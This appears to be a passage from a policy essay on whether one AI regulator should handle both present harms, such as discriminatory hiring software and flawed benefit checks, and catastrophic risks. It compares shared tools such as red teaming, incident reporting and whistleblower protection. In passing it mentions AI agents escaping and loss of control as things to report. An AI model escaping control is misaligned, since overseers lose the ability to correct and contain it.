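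Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave the committee an example of sectoral regulation failing. The tax authority used AI to look for people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63% of those cases the person had not left permanently. Some had come home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others had never boarded their flight. Stephenson said that health care was well regulated but social security was less so. She added that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking at how to regulate it.

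Her own commission is the closest test in this evidence of whether one body can handle different jobs. It enforces both the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, but has stronger powers under the Equality Act. It also took on new work, such as gender pay gap reporting, while its budget was frozen. Giving one organisation two jobs therefore doesn't guarantee that it will get the powers or money to do both.

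Ofcom is a more encouraging example. It regulates post, broadcasting and online safety, and employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Thirteen regulators would struggle to hire 60 each, so there is a good case for sharing these specialists. But neither organisation both handles complaints from the public and works to prevent a rare catastrophe, so their records are only indirect evidence about a single AI regulator.

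Breeze told the committee that the answer depends partly on whether AI is like electricity, in which case regulators in each field can deal with its effects, or more like medicines, in which case it may need its own regulator. AI arguably resembles both, since hiring software and diagnostic software raise different problems but may run on the same model. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on very different industries. They suggest that it work closely with existing regulators and adopt a separate approach for each sector. Breeze similarly said that Ofcom would want a coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom’s expertise to it.

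A central body could therefore supervise developers such as Alder and receive complaints about any AI system, then pass a patient's complaint about a medical chatbot to the health regulator. The law would have to say which of them handles the complaint if they disagree, or neither might deal with it.

### Which tools do both jobs need?

Whether the jobs belong together depends partly on how many tools they share.

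| Tool | Use against a discriminatory decision | Use against a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals a pattern that no single applicant can see | Reveals escapes and near misses |
| Access for auditors | Applicants' records and the software's decisions | The model without its safeguards, and records of training and security |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal that a company hid evidence of bias | Staff can reveal that a company hid a failed test |
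| Routes to redress | A new decision, or compensation | Compensation, up to what the company can pay |
| Right to contest a decision | Essential | Almost none |
| Power to stop training | Rarely any | Essential |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest tool to use for both kinds of harm, because an employee needs much the same protection from dismissal whatever she reveals. The other shared tools would need different rules for each harm. For example, a developer can report an escaped AI agent within a day, but discrimination usually becomes visible only after thousands of decisions, so a 24-hour deadline for reporting it would make little sense.

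The two kinds of harm also call for different levels of detail in the public record of incidents. A detailed entry about biased software would help applicants recognise what had happened to them, but one about how somebody got a model to help with a virus would help the next attacker. The regulator would have to publish some reports and withhold parts of others, and companies would have an incentive to claim that embarrassing information was dangerous.

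Auditors also need different skills for the two kinds of harm. To check the hiring software, they have to compare what happens to similar men and women, which takes statistics and knowledge of employment law. To check whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, they need virologists and someone who can remove the model's safeguards. Both teams need engineers, secure computers and a legal right to enter the company, so a joint inspectorate could save money by sharing these, even if few inspectors did both kinds of work.

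Some tools address only one kind of harm. Requiring employers to tell applicants about AI would do nothing to prevent an engineered epidemic, and protecting a model's weights from theft would not make job interviews fairer. A law limited to tools that address both kinds of harm would leave out the protections each group most needs.

### The case that the choice is false

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that legislators can address present and future harms together. They say both kinds require oversight at every major stage, from design and training to release and later changes. A legislature that starts with present harms can later amend its law to deal with new dangers instead of writing another. A law that also addresses catastrophic risks may win money and votes from people who don't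 usually worry about discrimination or privacy.

Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal whether a model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. A legislature that required red teaming to address one kind of harm would also get part of what it needed to address the other.

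This is a strong argument for building common foundations, and the human rights committee's plan shows what they might look like. But Tokson and colleagues offer less support for their claim that there is little reason to think addressing one kind of risk will impede addressing others. One of their own examples counts against it. They suggest that laws against immediate harms might discourage open-source AI, which is hard to regulate, and they consider this an advantage, but Richards and colleagues see such limits as a drawback.

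More directly, present harms could make a catastrophe more likely by weakening the institutions that would have to respond to it. If software wrongly accuses thousands of parents of benefit fraud, some of them may ignore the government when it tells them to shut down a dangerous system. Convincing fake videos of ministers could make people doubt a real emergency announcement. An agency that no longer understands its own automated decisions would find it harder to switch the software off.

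If this is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to fund work on present harms. The connection is plausible, but its strength is unknown and varies by harm. Protecting elections and public services would probably improve a government's ability to handle a crisis more than correcting one company's hiring software would. Victims of discrimination also deserve protection whether or not doing so helps prevent a disaster.

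### Where the two jobs compete

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute noted that the British government had set aside £10 million to develop existing regulators' AI capabilities and £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the regulators also have ordinary budgets and AISI's money covers several years. Still, nearly all the new money went to AISI, which suggests that giving the two jobs to separate organisations doesn't ensure that both get enough.

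A single regulator could be so busy with daily complaints that it neglects work without a deadline, such as supervising frontier models. Suppose it has 200 staff who each work 220 days a year, or 44,000 days in total. If it receives 20,000 complaints a year about automated decisions and each takes two days, complaints take up 40,000 days. That leaves 4,000 days, the equivalent of about 18 full-time staff, to supervise every frontier model. Managers might not notice the neglect until it was too late, because people don't file complaints about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

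The opposite could happen after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Ministers might tell the regulator to concentrate on loss of control, and the complaints would pile up. AISI's history suggests that governments change priorities in this way. It was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Mondaq reports that the human rights committee noted an apparent shift in government from safety to narrower security concerns. None of Burnham's four guardrails, as summarised by the Prime Minister's Office, mentions discrimination or a right to challenge a decision, though a promise that AI will be "a force for good, not harm" is broad enough to cover both.

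Legislators could reduce both dangers by giving each job its own budget, director and annual report to Parliament, while having the two share engineers, legal powers and a single place to complain. The regulator would lose some of the flexibility that makes a single body attractive, because it couldn't move money freely in an emergency. But any neglect would be visible, since anyone could compare the number of complaints it had settled with the number of models it had inspected.

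### One wide bill or several narrow ones?

A broader bill also gives more people a reason to oppose it. Utah's bill covered both child protection and catastrophic risk, and neither part passed, while Congress passed a stand-alone law on sexual deepfakes. Ireland's minister had planned to combine the AI bill with one on data, but the AI bill went ahead without the data provisions, according to the Oireachtas.

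In the US, the party numbers in the new Congress make this problem worse. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, a way of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. To override a veto from Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that a strong standalone bill would struggle to win enough votes at today's level of concern, but that whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches might win them.

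The British record supports narrow bills less clearly. The government has promised a bill limited to frontier AI but hasn't introduced one. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee that November made no commitment to an AI bill, an oversight body or statutory powers for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The main obstacle in Britain seems to be ministers' reluctance to legislate at all, which narrowing the bill hasn't overcome.

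Dealing with either kind of harm requires whistleblower protection and incident reporting, two measures that Wiblin thinks might win large majorities. Legislators could pass them in small bills without first settling the argument about priorities, but whom they helped would depend on the wording. A law that protects staff who report "catastrophic risks" would not protect an Alder employee who found that the company had hidden evidence of bias against women. Adding unlawful discrimination to the text would protect her, but the bill might then lose some of its Republican votes.
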